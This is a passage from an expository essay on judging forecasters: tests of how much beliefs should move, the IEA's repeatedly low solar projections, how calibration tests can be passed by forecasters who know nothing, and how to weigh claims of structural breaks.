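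The result of the critics' test can therefore depend on which kind of forecast they are testing. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) reports that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of American output for the next quarter pass a rationality test as means but fail it as medians or as most likely values. A forecaster who wants her revisions to be testable should publish the probability of arrival by a fixed year as well as a median date.

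The forecaster with the constant yearly chance can still be proved wrong. She gave 30 years without the invention a probability of only 12.5%. For about 43 such years the probability falls to 5%, low enough for the usual test to reject her forecast. The bets described earlier give the same result. A rival who bets each year that the invention will not arrive multiplies her capital by 1/0.933 after every year without it, so her capital doubles every decade and passes 20 times its starting value after a little more than 43 years.

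A less confident forecaster is much harder to refute because she claims less at the start. Suppose she also starts with a median of year 10, but is unsure about the yearly chance and lowers her estimate after each empty year, so that her initial probability of n empty years is 10/(10 + n). Her median moves back by two years for every empty year, which looks worse, but she is updating correctly, just as the first forecaster did. She initially gave 30 empty years a probability of 25%, and it would take 190 empty years to reach an outcome she gave only 5%.

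### How much a belief should move

Unpredictable revisions can still be too large. A forecaster might swing between 20% and 80% with every headline. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed how critics can tell that she changes her mind too much without having to judge the headlines.

They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a single revision from p to p′, some algebra gives

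(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The forecaster already knows 2p − 1 before the revision, and the average of p − p′ is zero by the martingale property, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, at each revision and over any series of them. Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole series is

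p₀(1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the first forecast.

Two tosses of a fair coin provide a check. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so expected movement is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

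Suppose a forecaster says 50%, then 80%, 30% and 70%, after which the event fails to happen and the probability becomes 0%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.49, which add up to 0.99. The expected movement was 0.25, so she may be irrational.

Critics cannot conclude that from one path. A quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of reaching k times its expected value (Markov's inequality). Movement of 0.99 is about four times the expected value, so a rational forecaster could show that much up to about 25% of the time. To reject rationality at the 5% level by this argument, critics would need movement of 5. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a working version of their paper, lowered this threshold to 2.69 and then to just under 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true threshold is about 1.31, which is still above the path's 0.99.

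Several such paths together can be decisive evidence that a forecaster is not rational. For a rational forecaster, a path's movement divided by its expected value averages 1, like the capital of a rival who makes a fair bet. If the events are independent, critics can multiply these ratios and apply Markov's inequality to the product. One such path has a ratio of 3.96, so the product is about 15.7 for two and about 62 for three. A rational forecaster would reach a product of 62 or more at most 1.6% of the time. As with the choice of rivals, the critics must pick the events beforehand.

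Multiplication also has a practical weakness, because one event with hardly any movement can wipe out the evidence from the others. Critics can add up the movement instead. Augenblick and Rabin show that for 20 independent events that all start at 50%, the total exceeds 16.2 at most 5% of the time. Twenty paths like the one above would total 19.8.

Too little movement is harder to prove. If the invention in the earlier example does not arrive within 10 years, the probability of arrival by year 10 falls from 50% to 0% in small steps, with a total movement of 0.026. This is about a tenth of the expected value, but it happens half the time, and an early arrival produces much more movement. Even 20 events are too few to set a lower limit by this method. With 200 events that start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and critics could reject rationality if the total fell below 14.6.

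These limits allow for the worst possible pattern of news. For practical work, Augenblick and Rabin prefer an ordinary test of whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero over many revisions. They simulated forecasters who gave the evidence 85% of its proper weight. With 100 series of forecasts, their test detected the error 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the best test based on correlations between revisions.

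However, the test measures whether beliefs tend to drift back towards 50% or away from it, so it doesn't count any revision that starts at exactly 50%. It also rarely detects a mistaken starting belief. When the simulated forecasters updated correctly but began at 60% instead of 50%, the test rejected them only 6% of the time, while a simple test of whether beliefs drift in one direction rejected them 52% of the time.

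A test of revisions also requires the forecaster's probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that critics can't show any series of expected values to be improbable unless they know something about the spread of possible outcomes. A forecaster may move an expected arrival date from 2035 to 2060 and back to 2032 and still be rational, if she thought all along that the event might be centuries away. Critics who see only her dates can't tell whether the swings were excessive.

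### What forecasters do in practice

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers made 593,218 probability assessments, and the organizers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This tendency seems to persist within individuals. Among those who made an above-average number of assessments, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

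Careless reporting could cause part of such an excess. If a forecaster adds random noise with variance σ² to each report, average excess movement rises by 2σ² per revision. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50% to explain the whole excess among the volunteers, which they found implausible. But noise could still distort results in other data. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested language models by regressing each change in a model's belief on the belief before it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy reports can make a rational agent appear to overreact in both this regression and the movement test.

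Betting markets come closer to the ideal. In over seven million observations from sports bets on the exchange Betfair, movement was 4.6% above uncertainty reduction, and the excess fell to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. They also tested the FanGraphs website's algorithm, which uses past games in similar situations to estimate each baseball team's chance of winning during a game, and found about 7% too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe the algorithm as well calibrated, even though its revisions fail their test, so good calibration doesn't guarantee good updating.

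Ordinary people may do much worse than the volunteers. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty.

The strength of the news may partly explain why Nordhaus's economists revised too slowly and the volunteers revised too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. The same forecaster can therefore revise too much after minor news and too little after important news. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) found that people who updated in small steps were the more accurate forecasters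 in a four-year tournament, so the remedy is not to revise less often.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes projections reaching decades ahead in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Its solar power projections are well known for being too low. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections from 13 editions against actual growth in solar installations. Each new projection started from a higher point than the last, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017).

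The following examples come from three pieces in pv magazine: *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and a column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of solar capacity in total by 2024 | The world reached 180 GW in January 2015 |
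| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Analysts expected a record 55 to 60 GW in 2015 alone |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | The world added 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 | The world added 593 GW in 2024 |

Critics could see before 2024 that the IEA's 2010 projection was too low, and the series of revisions had already exposed a fault in how the agency updated. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes that the IEA raised the starting point each year to match the latest data but never seemed to adjust the trend after the first year, and projected roughly constant additions from then on. Unlike the sales analyst, who re-estimated her growth rate after a miss, the IEA on Koomey's account corrected only the level, so if growth continued,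 its next projection was bound to be too low as well.

If each projection had been a median for the next figure, the probability of 12 results in a row above the projections would have been 1 in 4,096. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the misses overlap. One surprise can make two projections miss if the second is issued before the result of the first is known. The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency, complained that the 2015 edition relied on outdated data and did not account for the market's growth in 2014. But even six independent results in a row above the projections would have had a probability of only 1 in 64.

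The agency replies that these figures are not forecasts. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, told reporters in 2015 that the projections assume the government support in place on the day the agency makes them, and change if policies change. He added that the solar figures in its climate-driven scenario, which assumed strong support, were completely right. In *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, a later answer to critics, Birol again pointed to the agency's more ambitious scenarios and did not discuss the solar record. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that he also stressed that the four scenarios in the 2025 outlook were not forecasts.

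This defence is legitimate in principle, since a projection of what will happen if policies stay the same is not wrong when policies change. But it holds only if governments kept strengthening their support and this explains most of the extra growth. Koomey gives two reasons for doubt. First, the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so even constant yearly additions would keep making them cheaper. Cheaper panels should attract more buyers without any new policy. Second, if policy had driven the past growth, keeping the same policies should have allowed growth to continue, but the agency projected that it would stop at once.

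The comparison with the net-zero scenario also weakens the defence. That scenario assumes far stronger policies than governments had adopted, yet by 2024 actual additions had almost reached its highest annual level.

Critics and experts also dispute whether the projections affect what they describe. In 2019 a group of scientists, investors and others asked the agency to revise its outlook. Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019) reported that some critics thought low projections might discourage investment in clean energy, though several experts disagreed. If those critics were right, solar power would have grown faster without the projections, and the recorded misses would understate the error.

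The IEA has also repeatedly raised its ordinary forecasts of renewable energy, to which the policy defence does not apply. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021), the agency's forecast of renewable additions in 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had issued in May 2020. Part of that revision came from having overestimated the damage the Covid-19 pandemic would do. But the agency now also expected wind and solar capacity to surpass even the "accelerated case" it had published in November 2020, well after the pandemic began.

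## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test by updating

The tests described so far work best on a forecaster who says what he believes. One who only wants to look competent may choose his forecasts to suit the test. Suppose an analyst forecasts a device's yearly sales, and critics reject her if actual sales keep landing on the same side of her medians. She can alternate between medians of zero and a billion. Sales will then land above her median one year and below it the next, and she will pass without knowing anything about the device.

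Economists study this problem as a game. A tester announces a test, and a forecaster then issues probabilities for a series of events, such as rain on successive days. The forecaster may know the true probabilities or nothing at all. The tester wants a test that an informed forecaster will pass and an ignorant one will fail.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example of a test that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass just by correcting his past errors. The tester compares his average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster starts with 50%. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts have been too low on average, and 0% whenever they have been too high. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a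 percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

### Calibration without knowledge

A calibration test is harder to fool because the tester examines each stated probability separately. If the forecaster said p on n(p) of the t days so far, and it rained on a fraction r(p) of those days, his calibration score is

C = sum over all p of [n(p)/t] × [r(p) − p]²

A score of zero is perfect, but a forecaster who follows a fixed formula cannot be sure of a low score. If it rains whenever he says less than 50% and stays dry whenever he says 50% or more, each of his forecasts is off by at least 50 percentage points, and his score is at least 0.25.

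Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by drawing each forecast at random, with odds based on his past calibration errors. This works even against an imaginary opponent who controls the weather and knows his method and all his past forecasts, as long as the opponent doesn't know today's draw.

The economist Luciano Pomatto presents a very simple version in a set of lecture slides (Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*). The forecaster says only 25% or 75%, and the tester asks only that it rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days, apart from a margin that vanishes in the long run. The forecaster keeps two counts. The excess is the number of rainy days minus the number of dry days among those he gave 25%. The shortfall is the number of dry days minus the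 number of rainy days among those he gave 75%. Each morning he applies these rules:

1. If the shortfall is zero or negative, he says 75%.
2. Otherwise, if the excess is zero or negative, he says 25%.
3. If both are positive, he says 25% with probability shortfall/(excess + shortfall), and 75% the rest of the time.

Suppose that after 100 days he has said 25% on 40 days, of which 24 were rainy and 16 dry, and 75% on 60 days, of which 28 were rainy and 32 dry. The excess of rainy days over dry ones at 25% is 24 − 16 = 8, and the shortfall at 75% is 32 − 28 = 4, so he next says 25% with probability 4/(8 + 4) = 1/3. We can see why this works by adding the squares of the two counts. The sum is 64 + 16 = 80 today, and the table shows what it could be tomorrow.

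| Weather | If he says 25% (chance 1/3) | If he says 75% (chance 2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 9² + 4² = 97 | 8² + 3² = 73 | 81 |
| Dry | 7² + 4² = 65 | 8² + 5² = 89 | 81 |

The sum rises by one on average whether it rains or not, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the weather. The same is true whenever both counts are positive. When one is not, the forecaster can treat it as zero in the sum, which then rises by at most one. The expected sum after t days is therefore at most t, and neither count is typically much larger than √t, which is 100 after 10,000 days. If the forecaster said 25% on half of those days, an excess of 100 means that it rained on 51% of them, just over the tester's limit of 50%. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, by Foster and Hart, describes the general idea as choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve.

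With a finer grid of probabilities, the forecaster can bring his calibration score as close to zero as he likes. The tester could then look for patterns. If two dry days always follow two rainy ones and the forecaster says 50% every day, he is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and on even days taken separately, but not on days that follow two dry ones. Adding such checks does not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra (2011), who invented the method, report in their survey *Calibration* that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy every check on any countable list, even a list of all the checks that a computer could carry out. They add that calibration ensures only that his forecasts will, at some distant date, agree with the outcomes already seen, not that his next forecasts will be any good.

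### Why a better test does not help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of periods, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass about 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

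The proof again uses an opponent who picks the outcomes, perhaps by lottery, and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent has to reveal the lottery first, the forecaster can announce its probabilities. The lottery gives a probability to every sequence of outcomes, so it is one of the possible truths, and by assumption the forecaster then passes at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, under conditions that a finite test satisfies, he does not need to see the opponent's lottery. Because he has a good reply to every lottery, he also has a single lottery of his own that does as well, or nearly as well, against all of them.

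The tester created the difficulty by promising to pass any forecaster who announces the true process, whatever it is. An opponent who mixes several processes produces another process, so the promise also covers a forecaster who announces that mixture.

The theorem weakens the evidence from a pass but not from a failure, because correct forecasts would still fail such a test at most 5% of the time. The proof also shows only that a suitable lottery exists, and the lottery may be very hard to compute. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra (2009) that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he had a fast method for factoring large numbers, which most computer scientists think does not exist. A calibration test, by contrast, takes only a few lines of code to pass.

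Drawing an ordinary test at random from a known list doesn't stop an ignorant forecaster from passing either, if he knows the odds of each test. He can treat the draw as one large test and prepare for that. He needs to know the odds because, as Olszewski and Sandroni show, no single lottery passes all such tests at once.

### Yearly forecasts and complete theories

Sandroni's test ends after a finite number of periods. Olszewski and Sandroni studied what happens when the tester can wait as long as she likes before rejecting a forecaster, and found that it depends on what the forecaster gives her.

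Olszewski and Sandroni call a test future-independent if a tester who rejects one theory today must also reject any other theory that has made the same predictions so far, however much their later predictions differ. If a forecaster issues only one forecast per period, the tester has to use a test of this kind, because she never sees what he would have forecast in other circumstances. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any future-independent test almost as reliably as an informed one, even with unlimited data. Shmaya showed that the same is true of essentially all tests that use only the issued forecasts and the outcomes.

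If the forecaster instead hands over a complete theory at the start, covering every possible history, the tester can also use its predictions about events that have not happened. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with swans. For each theory, the tester finds a number m such that the theory gives at most a 1% probability that the first m swans are white and a swan of another colour turns up later. She rejects the theory if this happens. For a theory in which each swan is white with an independent probability of 99%, m is 459.

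A correct theory fails this test at most 1% of the time. An ignorant forecaster may pick his theory at random, but every theory has a finite m, so some number is larger than m for 99% of the theories he might pick. If the first non-white swan appears only after that many white ones, he fails with 99% probability. The tester could not run this test on yearly forecasts because she needs the theory's predictions about the distant future to find m.

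Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that the test catches an ignorant forecaster only if a very long run of white swans ends. If the second swan is black, almost every forecaster passes. Olszewski and Sandroni refer to more complicated tests that catch an ignorant forecaster on many more sequences.

The result is a reason to ask for a refitted model's updating rule as well as its forecasts. An analyst who publishes only a new forecast each year has not supplied the complete theory that her full rule would provide. Forecasting ten years ahead each time would not be enough, because Olszewski and Sandroni's result also covers forecasters who reveal their predictions for any fixed number of periods ahead.

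### Paying for falsifiable theories

The same paper also builds Popper's criterion into a contract. The tester pays a reward for a theory only if it is falsifiable, meaning that after any history the theory assigns probability zero to some finite continuation. If one of these continuations occurs, the forecaster pays a penalty that may be far larger than the reward. The tester never stops checking, and the ignorant forecaster judges the contract by the worst possible data.

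Some sequence of outcomes will refute any theory he picks, so he always risks the penalty. But he can reduce that risk by choosing the theory at random. Suppose he must declare one colour impossible before someone draws a ball from an urn with 100 colours. If he picks the colour at random, he has a 1% chance of being wrong whichever ball comes out. He can therefore expect to gain as long as the penalty is less than 100 times the reward.

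He can do even better over a long series. Suppose each outcome is either 0 or 1. He divides the future into blocks of 10, 11, 12 and more outcomes, picks one string of zeros and ones at random for each block, and declares that it cannot occur there. His theory is always falsifiable, because the forbidden string for the next block could occur. But the first forbidden string has only 1 chance in 1,024 of occurring, the next 1 in 2,048, and so on. The chance that any of them ever occurs is at most 1 in 512. If the penalty is more than 512 times the reward, he starts with longer blocks. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any positive reward and any penalty, however large, some way of choosing a theory at random gives him a positive expected payoff on every possible sequence.

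Requiring a theory to rule out some outcome doesn't screen out a forecaster who knows nothing, because the outcome can be trivial. The contract doesn't require him to rule out anything that a person without his theory would have expected. Another minimax argument shows that contracts that pay him when the data support his theory also fail.

A contract based on the swan test works in this model. The tester pays slightly more than 1% of the penalty in advance and collects the penalty if the theory fails. An informed forecaster accepts, since he has at most a 1% chance of failing. An ignorant one refuses, because in the worst case he is almost certain to fail. Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that refutation is a better guide for research than verification, though not in the form Popper proposed. The result depends on the ignorant forecaster being pessimistic, since a bolder one might take the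 money and bet that no such run of white swans will ever occur.

### Restricting the theories

A tester who rules out some processes in advance can expose an ignorant forecaster with a more ordinary test. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) worked out when this is possible.

Suppose each outcome is the toss of a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and the forecaster must name that chance. As in the earlier ten-year example, the tester invents a Bayesian rival who starts with all chances equally likely and refits after each toss. The forecaster passes if his number gave the whole record a higher probability than the Bayesian's successive forecasts did. With 1,000 tosses, a forecaster who knows the coin passes about 99% of the time. If 600 of the tosses land heads, only numbers between about 56% and 64% pass. Whatever lottery an ignorant forecaster uses to choose his number,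 for some coins his chance of passing is at most about 8%.

The test works because the Bayesian changes her forecasts as she learns, and no coin with a fixed chance of heads produces tosses that follow those changing forecasts. Pomatto generalizes this by proving that a class of processes is testable if and only if, for any distance below 1, some weighted average of its members is at least that far from every member. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities two processes give to any event, so it cannot exceed 1. He also shows that for a given amount of data and a given protection for true experts, some test of this likelihood-ratio type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other. When the number of periods is fixed in advance, the tester needs only period-by-period forecasts to run it.

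If the tester also admitted every Bayesian who learns the coin's chance from the tosses, an ignorant forecaster could submit such a learning rule, and no finite test could reliably separate him from an expert. This is a problem for refitted models, which are meant to learn from the data. Pomatto finds that Markov processes, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one, are testable. But the set of all models within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a trusted baseline is untestable. This divergence is a standard measure of how hard two models are to tell apart.

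The drawback of a restriction is that the tester rejects anyone whose theory falls outside it, even if he is right. If she had admitted only constant growth rates for sales of the new device, she would have turned away an analyst who correctly predicted that the growth rate would change.

### Comparing the forecaster with a rival

If an informed rival forecaster is available, the tester does not need to restrict the theories. Foster and Vohra's survey describes two tests that use a rival, both published in 2008. In Feinberg and Stewart's test, each forecaster must be calibrated even on just the days when the other gives a particular forecast. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. It always rains on the days when the second forecaster says 100%, so the first forecaster's 50% is badly calibrated on those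 days.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead compare the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the actual record, much as in the betting test described earlier. If the rival knows the true probabilities, the other forecaster has at most the usual 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 against her, and using a lottery cannot raise that chance.

These tests assume that at least one forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni later proved that if neither is, both can pass a test of this kind without coordinating. The ignorant forecaster must also not know his rival's forecasts in advance, or he could copy them. He would then get credit for her knowledge, but his forecasts would be as good as hers, so a reader who only wanted good forecasts would lose nothing.

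The comparison works because calibration is only one part of accuracy. The average Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, and lower is better. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The table shows three ways of forecasting rain that falls every other day. Foster and Hart (2023) use two of them to make this point, and the one that alternates between 90% and 10% comes from Foster and Vohra's survey.

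| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 90% and 10% fails a calibration test that the 50% forecaster passes, yet his Brier score is 25 times better. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that the refinement score reflects a forecaster's expertise. Randomising in response to past errors brings the calibration score towards zero but guarantees nothing about refinement. Calibrated forecasts still have some value. Foster and Hart show that, in the long run, someone who acts on them could not have done noticeably better by consistently treating one stated probability as another.

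A proper score has no fixed pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is, which the tester does not know. She therefore has to compare the forecaster with a rival, who need not be an expert. Anyone who noticed the pattern and said 90% and 10% in turn would multiply the tester's capital by 1.8 each day against the forecaster who always says 50%, and the capital would pass 20 times its starting value on the sixth day.

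The theorems also give little reason to doubt an analyst who refits honestly by a fixed formula. She neither tries to beat the test nor randomises her forecasts, so she would fail on some sequences of outcomes, and a good record is some evidence that her rule suits the data. Even a forecaster who does randomise needs a long record before the calibration method protects him. After ten yearly forecasts, the √t limit on his typical excess is about three years, or nearly a third of the record.

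## Structural change: a new trend or a failed model

After any miss, a forecaster can say that her model was right and the world changed, and sometimes she is correct. The sales analyst forecast 3,200 units for year 6, and sales came to 7,350. Perhaps a law that had kept the device out of most shops lapsed that January, so her five years of data described a market that no longer existed. Statisticians call such a lasting change in the process that generates the data a structural break. Critics need a way to tell when to believe a forecaster who blames a miss on one.

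### Why shifts in the average do most of the damage

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the late 1990s that one kind of break causes most systematic forecast failure. They call it a location shift, a change in the average value of a series or in its average growth rate. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain why. In a simplified version of their model,

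growth = θ + β × (z − κ) + noise

Here θ is average growth, z is something that affects growth (such as the device's price), κ is the average of z, and β is how strongly z affects growth.

Suppose the analyst has never heard of z and leaves it out. Her forecasts become less accurate but not biased, because z − κ averages zero. She will expect errors of this size, since leaving out z also made her model fit the past less well. A change in β makes her errors larger but does not push them in one direction, because z − κ still averages zero. If θ rises to θ*, however, her forecasts are too low by θ* − θ on average, and they stay too low until she changes her estimate of θ. Even a forecaster who knew the exact process before the shift would make the same error.

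If growth rose from 1 to 1.5 doublings a year, forecasts made one year ahead at the old rate would be too low by a factor of 1.4, and those made five years ahead by a factor of 5.7. Long runs of errors in one direction occur in practice. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that the Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters underpredicted American inflation in the 1970s, then overpredicted it for two decades after 1980.

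The argument holds only if the model has the right form for the trend, a condition that matters for technology trends. If the model assumes that the logarithms of sales follow a straight line but they actually curve upward, the analyst will see what looks like a series of small upward shifts in growth, even though there has been no structural change.

An analyst can test the two explanations by refitting her line to data from after the supposed shift. If growth shifted once, her forecasts should stop missing in one direction. If the logarithms curve upward, her forecasts will still be too low, as in the first example. A forecaster who has blamed three low forecasts on three upward breaks has probably chosen the wrong shape.

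### What a break does not excuse

Even a real structural break excuses less of a forecast's failure than the forecaster might hope. Hendry coined the word "forediction" for a forecast that comes with a story explaining it. Central banks publish such forecasts and often use them to justify a policy. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, ask whether a failed forecast also discredits the story and the policy.

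They use the example of Apollo 13, where an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon and NASA's forecast of the arrival time failed completely. This was not evidence against Newton's laws or NASA's algorithms, which NASA used to bring the crew home. But the story that the astronauts would land on the moon was false, and the plans that depended on it were useless.

Other causes of failure lead to different verdicts. If a statistical office misreported the latest figure, the model may be sound, but the story and the policy based on the forecast should still be dropped. After a shift in the average, Castle and colleagues reject the model too, because unlike NASA's forecast, it will keep failing until someone revises it. A factory owner who built for sales of 3,200 therefore needs a new plan, even if the analyst can blame a change in the law.

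This reasoning applies only if the story implies the forecast. Castle and colleagues suggest checking this by turning the story into numbers and comparing them with the published figures. If the story is only that sales will "grow strongly", a missed forecast does little to discredit it. Some evidence also suggests that bad forecasters can make good policy, though Castle and colleagues think this less likely when the failures are systematic. They cite an estimate by Sinclair, Tien and Gamber that the Federal Reserve's overprediction of output and inflation in 2007–08 kept policy too tight and reduced real growth by almost 1.5 percentage points.

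### Updating rules that allow for breaks

A forecaster who expects breaks can build them into her updating rule, most simply by giving old data less weight. Suppose that yearly growth equals a constant rate plus independent noise, and that the rate shifts after 20 years. The table shows how much of the shift is still missing from each rule's estimate. It also shows the squared error that comes from estimating the rate when no shift occurs, as a percentage of the noise variance.

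| Data used to estimate growth | Missed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Cost if nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 95% | 87% | 80% | 5% |
| All years, each weighted 20% less than the next | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| Last five years | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Latest year only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In their overview of forecasting with breaks, Castle and colleagues compare such rules to insurance, because they make forecasts noisier every year and help only after a shift.

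A rolling window, such as the last five years, eventually excludes all data from before the shift. Until then, it averages the old and new growth rates, so its estimate matches neither. It also fails if the shift is temporary, because the forecaster has discarded the data on the old rate by the time growth returns to it. She can hedge by averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, an approach that Rossi reports works well in practice.

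Discounting, the second rule in the table, gradually reduces the weight on older data instead of cutting it off suddenly. The estimated rate responds to a shift at once, although the old rate always has some influence on it. The weakness is that a freak year also affects the estimate at once. With these weights, an error in the latest growth figure moves the estimated rate by about a fifth of the error. Castle and colleagues note that one discounting method, the exponentially weighted moving average, does well in forecasting competitions.

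A forecaster can also use a model with time-varying parameters, in which the growth rate takes a random step each year. In the simplest case, with a long record, this gives the same central forecast as discounting. But the model also allows for future changes in the rate, so its forecast ranges widen faster than those from discounting as the forecast extends further ahead.

Such a model can fit almost any past data. In an extreme version, the analyst lets growth take a new value every year and uses the latest value as her forecast. This model exactly reproduces her sales growth of 0.70, 1.20, 1.20 and 0.70 doublings in years 2 to 5 and 2.30 in year 6. For year 7 it forecasts about 36,000 units, with an 80% range of 14,000 to 92,000. By year 11, the top of the range is almost a million times the bottom, compared with about seven times for the refitted straight line. Because its range is so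 wide, the flexible model is very hard to contradict, but it would be useless to anyone planning a factory.

Ordinary time-varying models limit how much their parameters can change each year, which reduces the drawbacks of letting them change. These models can still mislead, because a parameter may seem to drift when the model actually omits a cause. Rossi describes work by Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo suggesting that time variation in the parameters may result from a model that is too small.

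For abrupt breaks, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last break. The forecaster states beforehand the probability h of a break in any period. After each outcome, she updates the probabilities in three steps:

1. She multiplies the weight on each run length by the probability that its forecast gave to the outcome.
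2. She moves a fraction h of each weight to a run length of zero, and the rest to a run one period longer.
3. She rescales the weights to add up to one, and averages the forecasts for all the run lengths. Each of these forecasts uses only the data since its supposed break.

When the series is stable, this forecaster uses nearly the whole record. After a clear break, she can drop the old data within a few periods, and her forecast range widens because she has little data left. Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, and the breaks it found matched abrupt changes in the average. They also applied it to three years of daily share returns and more than a century of coal mining disasters. These series have hundreds or thousands of observations, far more than most technology trends.

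The method assumes that the parameters after a break are unrelated to those before, so it discards useful knowledge when a change is small or gradual. If the assumed noise has too few extreme values, the forecaster will mistake a freak outcome for a break. The results also depend on h, because a higher break probability makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains.

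### What declaring a break should cost

The stated break probability determines how much evidence the analyst needs to claim that the world changed. Suppose the analyst gave a 5% chance of a break each year. In natural logarithms, 0.05 scores −3.00 and 0.95 scores −0.05, so an account of year 6 that includes a break starts about 2.9 units behind one without a break. To make up the difference, the new growth rate must make the data at least 19 times as probable as the old rate did.

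The jump in year 6 alone does not make a break more likely than not. Suppose the analyst expects any new growth rate to be about one doubling a year, with a standard deviation of one doubling. If she knew that the old growth averaged one doubling with a standard deviation of 0.3, a break would gain 7.4 units and be about 80 times as likely as no break. But she has to estimate the old average and its noise from four growth figures. Allowing for that uncertainty makes growth of 2.30 doublings less surprising under the old rate, so the gain falls to about 2.0 units and the probability of a break is about 28%. A second year of equally fast growth would make a break in year 6 about twice as likely as no break.

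The verdict depends heavily on the stated probability of a break, so the analyst must choose that probability before she sees the miss. At 20% a year, the penalty for assuming a break is only 1.4 units, and year 6 alone would favour a break. At 1%, the penalty is 4.6 units.

An analyst who dates the break afterwards avoids the penalty. She picks the year that looks odd and sets the new rate to 2.30, which fits year 6 perfectly. Her fit would have improved after almost any miss, because adding a rate to a line can't make the fit worse. If she would have accepted a break in any of 20 years, a fair penalty for picking one of them is ln 20, again about 3 units, and choosing the new rate should add to that penalty. The same penalty applies to anyone who claims in hindsight that a trend has accelerated, as some analysts do about AI.

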